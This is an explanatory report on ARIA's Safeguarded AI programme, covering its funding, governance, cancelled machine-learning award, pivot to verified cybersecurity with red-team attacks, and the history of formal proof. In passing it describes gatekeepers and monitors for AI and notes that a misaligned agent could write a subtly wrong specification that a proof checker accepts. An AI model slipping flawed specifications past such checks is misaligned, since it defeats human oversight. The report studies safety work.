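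Even if a call invites theorists and experimenters equally, the awards may be very unequal if reviewers find experiments easier to believe. Checking this would mean sorting all 800 applications by method and comparing the success rates, and UK AISI gives unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback. The same doubt applies to NSF's "and/or" wording, because its reviews are confidential. It is also impossible to tell from written criteria how many theorists read a call and decided not to apply.

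AISI said on its page for *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

### How unusual ARIA's choice was

ARIA's £59m was a large sum for AI safety research in 2024. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's main backer, spent about $12m (roughly £9m) on technical alignment and oversight work that year. That is about half of what Safeguarded AI expected to spend in an average year. The estimate does not separate spending on experiments from spending on theory or proof.

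Other funders soon narrowed the gap with ARIA, which committed £59m to one plan. In 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40m in five months, and AISI's coalition put together £27m for a single round. Both spread their money widely, with Open Philanthropy's $40m averaging less than $2m for each of its 21 areas.

Safeguarded AI's subject was less unusual than its critics and supporters sometimes imply. American public funders were already paying for research on safety guarantees, and DARPA later required proof. These funders mostly had particular kinds of system in mind, such as autonomous vehicles or military logistics, and expected researchers to work with existing components. AISI shared ARIA's concern with AI systems more capable than today's, but took it up a year later and funded many approaches at once.

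Unlike the other funders, ARIA proposed using proofs about the physical world to make the most advanced AI safe, and it paid mathematicians to define the languages for those proofs before there was any system to test. NSF would have returned such a proposal without review.

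## Why ARIA backed the agenda

By the summer of 2023, ARIA had chosen its first programme directors, including Dalrymple, and by May 2024 it had committed £59m to the programme he designed. ARIA's unusual rules and its choice of director are both needed to explain this. The politics of 2023 and Britain's strength in the relevant mathematics may also have helped, but the case for them rests mostly on inference.

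### Rules that favour neglected ideas

Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, ARIA "may give particular weight" to the potential for large benefits from research "that carries a high risk of failure". The Act allows ARIA to fund such research but does not require it to, and it does not mention AI.

The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, then responsible for ARIA, wrote in its *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) that it expected ARIA to achieve only a small fraction of its goals in full. It still expected to get something from the failures, for example when researchers solve part of a problem or come across another promising technology. The department also thought that at least some of ARIA's projects probably "would not be undertaken by other bodies".

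This tolerance can change a funding decision, as a rough calculation shows. Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate his approach in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Suppose it would be worth £2bn and the programme has a 5% chance of bringing it about. The expected benefit is then £100m against a cost of £59m, so a funder that weighs the size of the benefit should accept the plan, even though a panel that asks whether it will probably work should reject it. But nobody can check the 5%, and at 2% the expected benefit falls to £40m, less than the cost.

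ARIA's own criteria go further than the Act by making neglect a condition of funding. An opportunity space must be important if true, under-explored relative to its potential impact, and ready for new people or resources. A programme must have the potential to change what people think is possible, offer very large returns, and be unlikely to succeed without ARIA.

In *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI*, Dalrymple (2023) presented evidence that proof-based methods were neglected: fewer than 0.4% of papers at top AI conferences mentioned keywords related to mathematical proof or similar methods. This counted in the proposal's favour under ARIA's criteria, though a sceptical reviewer could take it as a sign that the field had considered proof and moved on. The keyword count does not show why so few papers mentioned these methods, so it is consistent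 with both readings.

Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, defended this preference in the Good Science Project's *An oral history interview with ARIA*. He wanted ARIA to increase the variance in what gets funded by backing ideas that a minority believed in and that a panel seeking consensus would turn down. He reasoned that funding ideas everyone likes adds no variance, and that ideas nobody likes are probably bad. Gur gave the interview after Safeguarded AI had started, and his main example was a programme on synthetic plants, so the interview is only indirect evidence about Dalrymple's plan. Still, his description fits guaranteed safe AI well, because it had a few eminent supporters and most of the field ignored it.

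ARIA's rules were necessary, because a funder that required broad agreement or early experimental results would probably have refused to fund the theory work. But many other neglected ideas would also have fit those rules, so the rules don't explain why ARIA chose this one.

### What ministers could and could not do

DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) states that "ARIA, not ministers" decides which programmes to run. It also removes two usual checks on public spending. During its first multi-year settlement, ARIA needed only one business case for the whole agency, so Safeguarded AI did not need its own. Public bodies also normally seek approval for "novel" or "contentious" spending, but ARIA does not have to do so merely because the research it funds is novel or contentious.

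The Act, the framework agreement and ARIA's guide to project selection divide the main decisions like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the chair and the first chief executive | Secretary of State | |
| Appointing later chief executives and other executive board members | ARIA's chair, after consulting the other non-executives | The Secretary of State can refuse only on national security grounds |
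| Choosing programmes | ARIA | Must have regard to benefits for the UK |
| Choosing projects within a programme | The programme director | Must follow ARIA's standard review process |
| Giving ARIA orders | Secretary of State | National security only |
| Setting ARIA's grant | Secretary of State | Can attach conditions |
| Closing ARIA | Secretary of State, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament | Not before February 2032 |

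ARIA's duty to have regard to benefits for the UK is loose. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, found it unclear how ARIA's awards to American firms met this aim. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK.

Ministers had influence through the people they appointed. Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, made Gur chief executive and gave him the job of setting the agency's agenda, according to the government's announcement, *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency*. The government's chief scientific adviser sits on the board. DSIT can also ask the board to explain decisions that worry ministers, and ARIA tries to warn DSIT before announcing significant programme funding. Ministers may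 therefore have heard about Safeguarded AI before the public did, but the programme did not need their approval.

### A director who brought his own plan

The application form for ARIA's first programme directors first asked applicants what they would do with up to £50m to bring about a step change in human progress. ARIA's *Introducing our Programme Directors* (2023) reports that nearly 400 people applied. The agency spent over 80 hours reviewing the applications, about 12 minutes each, and 66 hours on interviews. After a day with the finalists, it chose eight people and announced their names on 11 September 2023.

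For its second cohort, ARIA planned a technical interview with an outside expert and invited some board members to meet the finalists. The 2023 announcement mentions neither step, so it doesn't show whether a specialist in machine learning or formal verification examined Dalrymple's ideas before ARIA hired him.

Some of the eight arrived with little more than a field of interest. Gur recalled that Angie Burnett, a plant scientist, came to ARIA thinking about food security. She settled on synthetic plants after talking to biologists who thought plants were too difficult to work on, and after a workshop of about 50 people. Fisher's later call for directors, *Become an ARIA Programme Director*, tells applicants they don't need a fully formed plan.

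Dalrymple had already published a draft of his agenda in December 2022. The bibliography of his opportunity space includes an explanation of "davidad's bold plan for alignment" and a list of AI safety problems with his proposed solutions. When Wonkhe, a higher education news site, reported on the new directors, it described his task as finding mathematical ways to guarantee safe and reliable AI.

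Dalrymple also moved quickly. His opportunity space, which ARIA later named *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), is dated 23 November, ten weeks after his appointment was announced. The programme thesis followed in February.

The evidence suggests fairly strongly that ARIA would not have funded this agenda without Dalrymple. The Act did not call for research on AI safety. When ARIA introduced its directors, it gave four examples of areas they might explore, and AI safety was not among them. ARIA chose people before subjects, so its research depended on the ideas they brought. Its first quarterly update describes the search for directors as its main task and names no subject they should cover. Matt Clifford, the agency's chair, wrote in its annual report for 2023–24 that it would "live or die" by the quality of the people it attracted.

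The agenda depended less on him by 2026, when Ammann was in charge. That August, ARIA moved the opportunity space into a broader one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere" without narrowing its remit.

### Who approved the programme

ARIA said in September 2023 that it would publish each director's progress and ask for feedback before considering a programme for "ARIA budget approval". In that announcement, ARIA did not specify whether the chief executive, a committee or the board would approve the budget. Under the framework agreement, the chief executive is responsible for safeguarding ARIA's public funds, and the board is the main channel of control within the agency. As chief executive, Gur was therefore answerable for the £59m, whoever approved it.

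In his interview, Gur said a board member had suggested to him that one of ARIA's biggest risks was having chosen the wrong programmes. Gur disagreed. He thought nobody could know in advance which speculative programmes would succeed, so ARIA had to decide only whether an opportunity space was a productive direction for research. Each space rests on a few stated beliefs, and anyone who accepts them should also accept that work there could produce something valuable.

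Under this approach, the beliefs need most of the scrutiny. Dalrymple listed three. Two were his familiar claims that advanced AI could threaten civilisation and that testing cannot certify it reliably. The third was that it will eventually be possible to build models that people can audit and that comprehensively capture the physical and social conditions for human flourishing.

That third belief is more ambitious than the power-grid example requires, and it is close to what Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds later disputed. Anyone at ARIA who accepted it as a premise had already sided with Dalrymple on the main technical question. The word "eventually" makes the belief very hard to refute, and it leaves open whether such models could arrive before a programme ends. Dalrymple was more cautious elsewhere in the document and allowed that formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible.

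Gur described working through Burnett's ideas with her and the rest of the cohort. If Dalrymple's ideas went through the same process, the colleagues assessing them would have come from other fields. The other seven directors worked on medical imaging, brain monitoring, computer hardware, plants, neuroscience, vision and electrochemistry, and Gur had trained in materials science. They could ask whether the argument was coherent and whether the area was really neglected, but none had a background that would have made it easy to judge a theorem about world models. ARIA did invite public comments, and Dalrymple changed the order of his funding calls in response to feedback about applications.

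### Bletchley, the new institute and Matt Clifford

The government held the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 and launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the same time. Both came too late to explain why ARIA hired Dalrymple. A wider shift in opinion about AI risk could have played a part. In May 2023, leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Dalrymple cited it in his case for the programme.

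The summit may also have influenced the later budget decision. ARIA published the opportunity space three weeks after the summit and committed the £59m within about six months of it. Clifford chaired ARIA and had helped prepare the summit for the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Under the framework agreement, ARIA's board normally communicates with the secretary of state through its chair. Amin and Wichers describe Clifford as a former "AI tsar" to Keir Starmer, but Starmer became prime minister only in July 2024, after ARIA had launched the programme.

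This shows only that Clifford could have encouraged the programme. Neither the opportunity space nor ARIA's quarterly updates on how its directors developed their programmes mention the summit. Public explanations like these would probably leave out a private conversation, so they can't rule one out. ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law, which makes the matter harder to settle. DSIT is not exempt and may release information it holds about ARIA, so a request to DSIT would be one way to look for contacts about the programme.

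The first versions of Dalrymple's thesis promised to coordinate with AISI, and by August 2024 he was calling the programme and the institute "deeply complementary". AISI would do technical work that directly informed policy, while ARIA would pay for fundamental research that might open up new options in three to ten years. This division of labour helped make the political case for funding research at ARIA when the government had just set up AISI to work on AI safety. Dalrymple also offered to help AISI assess how guaranteed safe AI could support a safety case, and hoped for international collaborations "pioneered by the UK".

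Dalrymple also had a technical explanation for the timing. He wrote in 2023 that much of the exciting work combining AI with formal methods had become feasible "only this year", with the latest language models, and that formal methods were starting to apply to neural networks with more than 100 million parameters. This was his evidence that the field was ripe, and it would have met ARIA's criterion even if Britain had not held a summit. Politics may still have influenced the timing, but everything ARIA published can be explained without it.

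### British mathematics

Britain had people who could do the theoretical work, as its universities have been prominent in formal methods for decades. In the 1970s Robin Milner and colleagues at Edinburgh built LCF, a proof-building program whose design survives in several of today's proof assistants. Dalrymple had come to ARIA from a research fellowship in AI safety at Oxford.

He used none of this to argue for the opportunity space, which he defended on grounds of danger and neglect. His thesis even left open whether the programme could find strong enough participants in the UK, or attract them there, for the machine-learning work, which he wanted to place in a single British institution.

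The Act does not require ARIA to choose fields in which Britain is strong. It allows ARIA to support work abroad, and one of the theory projects went to the University of Pisa. Britain's many logicians and category theorists probably made it easier to fill the first call for proposals. But ARIA's other early programmes covered fields as different as plants and computer hardware, so it evidently did not need a national tradition in formal methods to take an interest in a subject.

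### An agenda that other audiences could read

Machine-learning researchers find the work hard to judge, but it may look familiar to an engineer, who would recognise the main parts of the plan, including a written specification, a model of the system being controlled, a monitor and a backup controller. ARIA promised quantitative guarantees like those people expect "for nuclear power and passenger aviation", and Dalrymple compared his safeguards to those society expects of critical infrastructure. His examples were electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.

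Officials would recognise a numerical limit on risk. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has long treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as roughly the most that an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public. Dalrymple's example of a specification uses the same number, although his limit applies to a single run of a world model and covers any kind of harm. A machine-learning benchmark score has no such counterpart in regulation. If a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, an official still has to work out how much harm the other 2% would do.

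The comparison with nuclear power and aviation has the same weakness as Dalrymple's comparison with bridges, because engineers in those industries also rely heavily on tests. They have had decades of operating experience to find out what their models left out. Dalrymple proposed using proof to reach a similar standard for new AI systems before any such experience existed.

The people who made ARIA's decision came mainly from science, engineering and investment, and Dalrymple's public documents suited such readers. They plausibly found a promise of engineering safety more persuasive than a panel of machine-learning researchers would have. This is an inference from their backgrounds, because ARIA did not explain in its announcements what persuaded them. Gur's account suggests a simpler reason, that ARIA was looking for neglected ideas with committed supporters. The agenda's clarity to officials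 mattered even less to the approval, since they had no vote on it, though it may have made the programme easier to defend afterwards.

ARIA decided to fund Safeguarded AI about two years before Kathleen Fisher became its chief executive in February 2026, so her expertise cannot explain the decision. Fisher already had experience with government-funded technical work of this kind. According to Chemistry World, DARPA ranked her cybersecurity programme as its most influential of the previous decade.

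ARIA first funded the parts of the agenda that outsiders could not understand. An official, like most engineers, can understand a limit of 1 in 10,000 without being able to tell whether a new branch of category theory will help anyone achieve it. Under ARIA's procedures, the programme director made that judgement.

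## What was funded, cancelled and replaced

ARIA made its first Safeguarded AI awards for mathematics, as Dalrymple's plan required, and left machine learning until later. By autumn 2025, when the machine learning was due to be funded, Dalrymple no longer thought it was worth the money. ARIA cancelled an £18m award, almost a third of the programme's budget, and over the next year it also moved the programme's applications from physical systems to cybersecurity.

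### The first awards

ARIA funded 22 theory projects. British universities led most of them, but ARIA also paid two teams at Tallinn University of Technology, one at Pisa and two independent researchers. By August 2026 ARIA listed 15 of the projects as active and seven as closed. One of the closed projects was Ohad Kammar's at the University of Edinburgh, on the "core representation underlying safeguarded AI". The closed projects may have finished their work, and ARIA did not say whether it had ended any of them early.

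In August 2024 ARIA appointed Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who had co-written *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, as the programme's scientific director. The post still existed in April 2025, when ARIA offered some applicants a meeting with the scientific director. By October 2026 ARIA listed five people on the programme team, including Dalrymple as an adviser but not Bengio, who may well have given up the post by then.

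The first awards for applications went to nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The teams were to write models and specifications for particular industries, test the programme's tools and work out how to measure success. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains to find out where a controller with a guarantee would be useful. ARIA planned to narrow its focus to two to four areas in July 2026 and then fund products that companies could use.

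ARIA offered £14.2m to three to six teams to build the tools, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI*. Some would turn the theorists' languages into working software, and others would design the screens and assistants people would use to work with it. The projects were to last 27 or 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether each should continue. A separate call invited social scientists to study how different groups could agree on acceptable risks.

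### One organisation for the machine learning

In April 2025 ARIA offered £1m, shared among up to five small teams, for three and a half months of work on full proposals. It planned to then give £18m to a single organisation, which would do all the machine-learning research from early 2026 to the end of 2027. Anyone could compete for the £18m, even if they had not won one of the small grants.

The organisation would train copies of a frontier model for four connected parts of the gatekeeper workflow: helping experts write the world model, reasoning from it, checking proposed actions against the specification, and training the controller and its backup.

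ARIA worried that people could misuse the results. It therefore excluded companies and universities, although either could set up an affiliated non-profit. ARIA asked for a British base, world-class security and a board whose sole mission was to serve society at large. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6m from other funders, who could make their money conditional on ARIA's funding. Proposals could have up to 10 pages on the research and up to 40 on how the organisation would run.

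Few groups could have met these terms. The call was open from 25 June to 1 October 2025, so a team that started when it opened had 14 weeks to design an institution, find staff and raise the outside money.

The rest of the programme depended on the winner. The new organisation was to approve the requirements for the tools by May 2026, then supply the AI that the application teams needed, and take over maintenance of the finished code in August or September 2027. The application teams had to deliver by the end of 2027, so the schedule was tight even before frontier models disrupted it, with about four months at most to use the complete tools.

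### The cancellation

Dalrymple described the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). He had told Ammann and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that they would more likely than not award the £18m to nobody. Rowstron suggested stopping the competition immediately. Dalrymple had not realised that this was possible "so close to applications closing", but he quickly agreed. They then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive at the time, who also agreed.

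ARIA had warned applicants in April that it might fund "zero teams" if it lacked confidence in all of them. Dalrymple said that a dedicated team now seemed worth much less than when the programme started. He did not say that the applicants were weak. He also did not mention the strict conditions, which may have put off good candidates.

It is unclear when the applicants found out. ARIA had scheduled its review of the proposals for 27 October and promised to notify applicants on 17 November, although the same call also said December. The public announcement came on 28 November, in the interview and in ARIA's newsletter. Dalrymple did not say when the conversation with Rowstron took place or how soon the applicants heard. His remark about the deadline places the decision around the start of October, so ARIA could have told applicants at any point in the next eight weeks, possibly even before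 they submitted. The timing matters to a team without a first-phase grant, which might have written 50 pages and secured £3.6m in pledges at its own expense.

### Why the plan changed

ARIA gave three reasons for its changes, at different times and for different decisions.

Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning award because he expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He said each of the last four or five models had been more capable than he expected, and cited measurements by METR, a non-profit that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. An organisation that started in 2026 might have spent two years teaching a model skills that newer models would have on release. Dalrymple had anticipated this problem in the April call, which asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years and to allow for general progress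 in AI.

Dalrymple cited measurements of software research and development. They are decent evidence that AI models will get better at writing world models and searching for proofs, since both resemble programming, but weaker evidence about training a controller that runs a power grid and comes with a guarantee. He claimed only that "many" of the capabilities would arrive by default.

The second reason came in 2026, when ARIA dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems. Dalrymple had wanted to keep frontier AI inside a secure facility and let out only narrow products that had passed a check. According to ARIA, progress had since falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Open release weakens the case for gatekeepers as a defence against misuse, because a criminal who can use a dangerous model directly doesn't need the copy behind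 the gatekeeper. It hardly affects the case for them as good engineering, since a grid operator would still benefit from a controller with a guarantee. ARIA did not name the models it had in mind or say whether "openly available" meant that anyone could download them or only that anyone could pay to use them.

Ammann added the third reason in the new thesis, writing that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become "less likely". She gave no evidence and referred readers to the November interview, in which Dalrymple talked about the pace of AI but did not mention international agreement. Her claim is still plausible, because governments that expect very powerful AI within a few years have little time to agree on a method nobody has demonstrated. If they don't agree, each country has to withstand AI systems that never passed through a gatekeeper. This is why Ammann turned to what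 she calls societal resilience, and why cybersecurity came first.

Dalrymple also favoured software because researchers find out much faster whether an idea works in computing than in physical industries, and he wanted results sooner because there was less time before AI changed society. He also pointed out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet to send signals that once travelled along dedicated wires. His first idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect those connections.

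### A new director and a new thesis

In early 2026 Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. ARIA said she had "effectively been running" the programme alongside Dalrymple. It also said the existing contracts, funding and objectives for tools would not change.

Dalrymple had asked how anyone could safely use an AI system that might be dangerous. In her thesis of 20 May 2026, Ammann started from a different problem, which is that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and nobody can check it at that speed. She moved the £18m into the tools because she wanted them to cover more kinds of system and be ready sooner.

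The main tool is a new kind of database for models, programs and proofs. Suppose it holds a model of a water tank that a pump fills at up to 40 litres a second and a drain can empty at 45. A stored theorem states that the tank never overflows. Two AI agents work on separate copies. One raises the pump's limit to 44, still below the drain's 45. The other fits a cheaper drain that handles only 42, still above the pump's original 40. Each can prove that its own version is safe.

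When the agents combine their work, the pump can deliver 44 litres a second but the drain can remove only 42, so the tank can overflow. Ordinary version control compares lines of text, so it would accept both changes because they are on different lines. Ammann wants the database to store the meaning of each statement and to require a proof before it accepts a change that affects a theorem. It would then reject the combination and identify the rule that the two changes broke together. Thousands of agents could work in parallel on their own copies, and whatever reached the shared version would be correct, provided the checker and its axioms were sound.

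Ammann compares the project, in its most ambitious form, to the relational model, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and most business databases still use. That is a high standard, because Codd's idea mattered only after other people had built products on it and companies had adopted them. Ammann accepts this, and expects the toolkit's most important uses to come after the programme ends. She has not yet settled who will maintain it then. The 2025 plan gave that job to an organisation that ARIA would choose, but ARIA never chose one.

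The theorists' work remains part of the new thesis. The language is still meant to combine known and unknown probabilities, specifications can compare an AI's actions with doing nothing, and a physical system may have a monitor and a backup controller. In May 2026, four months before the theorists were due to hand over a full definition of the language, Ammann still described it as something the programme aimed to deliver.

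She relies more than Dalrymple did on AI systems that cooperate. With the proof checker, nobody has to trust the agents blindly, but she writes that the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". A misaligned agent can write a subtly wrong specification, and the checker will accept a correct proof that the specification is met.

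Dalrymple had originally wanted to keep most of the machine-learning algorithms secret. In the November interview he proposed publishing the tools so that frontier companies, whose speed had upset the programme's plans, could train their models on them. A proof checker is useful for training because it is much harder to fool than a set of tests. He called the proposal "a win-win", because better models would make the tools more useful.

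### Builders and attackers

ARIA opened a £20m cybersecurity call on the day the thesis appeared. The argument for the call concerns "pure cyber", ARIA's term for attacks that work only by sending bits to a machine. An attacker has to find an input that makes a program do something its designers did not intend, and if a proof covers every input, no such input exists. The term excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or pick up physical signals from a device. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA asked whether AI-assisted proof was ready for an effort on the scale of the worldwide computer repairs made before the year 2000.

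One suggested target is SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. Attackers can send it any sequence of bytes, and a single bug can give them control of millions of machines. A team would prove that no sequence gives anyone access without proper authentication.

Another is the software that decides which devices may join a private network and what each may reach. The theorem would state that only authorised devices receive the settings they need, including after someone's access has ended. ARIA's sketch treats the list of identities as trusted, so the theorem would still hold if a clerk registered a thief's laptop as an employee's and the thief got in.

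Because a proof can miss such things, the call pairs builders with attackers. ARIA planned to fund between three and six "Blue Teams", at about £2.5m to £3.5m each, to build verified components. A single "Red Team", at £2m to £3m, would attack all of them. No organisation could do both. The work runs in eight-week cycles:

- For six weeks the Blue Teams build and verify a component, while the Red Team watches and prepares.
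- For one week the Red Team attacks, and then reports every attempt along with instructions for repeating any that succeeded.
- For one week the Blue Teams study the report and agree on a harder target with ARIA.

ARIA chose short cycles because it could not predict how good AI would be at proof a year later. Short cycles also mean that a bad target wastes at most two months. Under the 2024 plan, a flaw in the theorists' language might have gone unnoticed until the application teams tried to use it.

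ARIA expected each team to budget up to £200,000 a cycle for computing, so seven cycles could cost £1.4m, nearly half of a £3m award. Teams keep the software they write but must publish every specification and proof. If they have not moved towards using or selling a verified system within a year of finishing, ARIA can require them to release it or give the commercial rights to someone else.

Outsiders can judge the Red Team's results without understanding the mathematics, which they could not do with the theory projects. A successful attack would show that the specification, the assumptions or the checker had a flaw. A failed attack would show much less, because one team would have searched for only a week, while real attackers can spend years on a target. Dalrymple considered this kind of evidence weak when AI developers relied on it.

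### Awards to December 2026

In August 2026, between the call and the awards, ARIA merged its 14 research areas into seven. "Mathematics for Safe AI" and "Collective Flourishing" were folded into an existing area, "Trust Everything, Everywhere". Safeguarded AI kept its £59m. The merged area also covers more distant subjects, such as the privacy of brain data, according to The Sociable's *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026). Kathleen Fisher, the new chief executive, said she would place a programme of her own there.

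ARIA published its article on the cybersecurity awards on 29 October (*All Insights*). The eight projects share £22m, according to ARIA's *Insights*, an average of £2.75m each. ARIA says they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The containment work is closest to Dalrymple's original purpose, since it would put a verified barrier around an AI system.

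Eight projects is more than ARIA had planned for. In its call, ARIA told prospective Red Teams to expect three to five Blue Teams at a time. If all eight projects are building components, the Red Teams have to examine at least three more systems than that in the same week, or ARIA has to hire more attackers.

The call stayed open after these awards. The next deadline was 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. By December, ARIA was reviewing applications every quarter and it expected to fund only a few more. The cybersecurity work ends in November 2027, so new teams have to start by the end of January 2027 to complete even a ten-month project, the shortest the call allows.

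| Part of the programme | What ARIA offered | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 22 projects | 15 active and seven closed in August |
| First applications | Nine teams | Free to finish; second phase dropped |
| Tools | £14.2m for three to six teams | Continuing, with the £18m added |
| Machine-learning proposals | £1m for up to five teams | Finished |
| Machine-learning organisation | £18m for one non-profit | Cancelled |
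| Cybersecurity | £20m planned, £22m for eight projects | Under way and open to more applicants |

These sums are hard to fit into £59m. The original tools budget, the £18m that Ammann added to it, the £1m for proposals and the £22m for cybersecurity come to £55.2m. That would leave £3.8m for 22 theory projects, nine application teams and the social scientists, or an average of at most about £120,000 for each theory and application project. ARIA probably spent less than it had offered in some of these areas, or put part of the £18m somewhere other than tools.

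Nobody can yet judge the cybersecurity projects by their results. Even a team that started on the planned date of 1 September would have completed only one cycle by the beginning of December.

### Adaptation or abandonment

The aims of the programme changed as much as its budget.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that frontier AI can do valuable work in critical settings with guarantees, and build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers | Make formal modelling and proof far faster and more widely usable, so that society is harder to harm |
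| What the first proofs are about | An AI controller in a modelled part of the physical world | Security software |
| Place of frontier AI | In a secure facility, with only checked products leaving it | In fleets of agents that write code, models and proofs |
| Source of the machine learning | A new non-profit | Whatever AI developers release |
| First applications | Such fields as power grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Cybersecurity, with physical systems to follow |
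| Sign of success | A controller in everyday use that outperforms existing ones | Components that withstand attack and that people adopt |

On one reading, ARIA adapted sensibly. It lets directors stop work to avoid spending money on an outdated plan, and Dalrymple did so before anyone had signed a contract for the £18m. The new work is in a field where even the sceptics thought formal methods were useful. ARIA also had evidence that this work could succeed, because Fisher's earlier programme at DARPA had produced verified software that withstood determined attacks on real vehicles. In November 2025, ARIA said its conviction in the vision was unchanged. Most of the theory work and all of the tools work continued.

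On the other reading, ARIA gave up the claim that had made the programme distinctive. Dalrymple had promised the sceptics that a competitive controller with a proof would be in everyday use. No part of the programme is now meant to train such a controller, and the call that might have put one into everyday use is gone. DARPA had already shown that verified software can resist attack. If the cybersecurity teams succeed, they will show that AI makes such software cheaper and larger. That would be valuable, but it would not help answer the question about AI systems in the physical world.

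The first reading fits the tools well, because a better language and a better proof database are useful for both a firewall and a power grid, and Dalrymple would have needed them in any case. It also fits the decision not to create a new machine-learning organisation, if his forecast about frontier models was right.

The second reading fits the gatekeeper agreement, which Ammann openly set aside, and largely fits the physical applications. She still lists grids and medical devices as later targets and has raised the possibility of another call for applications in 2027. But the programme ends in December 2027, so a new project would have only a few months for work that was originally given about 18.

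Dalrymple's explanation for the cancellation is also an argument for keeping the physical demonstration. If ordinary frontier models were about to supply the missing skills, the application teams could have used them, which would have made the test cheaper. ARIA would presumably reply that work on software gives quicker results and that the threat to software is more urgent. Both points are reasonable, but they only justify doing software first. They don't show that a verified grid controller is impossible or not worth having. ARIA has not claimed that they do, and nobody in the programme tried to build one and failed.

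The nine application teams are doing most of the remaining work on that question. ARIA let them finish their first phase and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. One of the teams, HASH, is still working with companies on pharmaceutical supply chains.

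## Whether AI is making proof cheap enough

Dickson saw the lack of provably safe products on the market as a sign that proof was impractical. Goldhaber and Omohundro blamed a shortage of people skilled at writing proofs, and expected AI to supply the missing skill. Evidence since 2025 can settle part of this disagreement. AI has sharply reduced the work of writing proofs about software, as ARIA assumes it will in its cybersecurity call, but it has done much less to reduce the work of deciding what to prove.

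### What proof cost before AI

The best-known figure for the labour of writing a proof by hand comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do only what its specification allows. The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and libraries. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

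The specification took comparatively little work, about four person-months, although the first stage of the proof then led to roughly 300 changes to it.

Klein and colleagues thought that a team using their methods could build and verify another kernel with eight person-years of work, about twice the estimated effort of developing seL4 without assurance. They also compared their costs with those of a demanding security certification, which an industry rule of thumb puts at $10,000 a line, or $87m for seL4. So proof could already compete on price when a buyer wanted very high assurance and the program was small.

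The proof also uncovered 144 defects in the code, beyond the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had already found. Many were simple typing errors, some serious enough to crash the kernel or let an attacker in. The comparison somewhat understates what testing can find, since neither the student projects nor the port was a systematic search for bugs.

Re-verifying the kernel after a change could take a great deal of work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on. Needing that much work is a serious problem for software that changes every week.

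The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, and a bug in it can introduce a fault into a program that somebody has proved correct. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, described CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C with a proof of roughly this statement:

for every source program S and compiled program C: if the compiler turns S into C, and S never performs an undefined operation, then everything C can do is something S allows

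As Leroy pointed out, a compiler that rejects every program also satisfies this theorem, so engineers still have to test whether CompCert compiles the programs they need. The proof did not cover the parser that reads the C code, or the assembler and linker that produce the final file.

The first version of CompCert took about three person-years over five years. In *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy (2011) gave a later total of four person-years and 50,000 lines. For some steps he proved only that a checker was correct, and let unverified code propose the answer. Dalrymple's plan separated proof search from proof checking in the same way.

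### Verified aircraft under attack

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether proofs would help against real attackers. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, described it with two colleagues from the agency in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). The attackers were professional security testers who knew the design and had all the source code, but had to work remotely.

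The testers began with six weeks of access to ordinary, unverified vehicles. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves.

Researchers then spent 16 months replacing the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They wrote much of it in a new language that rules out memory errors, the source of many common attacks. They did not prove that all of the code was correct in the way that seL4 is, but they did prove three properties of the whole system:

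- No program can read or write memory that it should not.
- The aircraft discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- The motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the aircraft.

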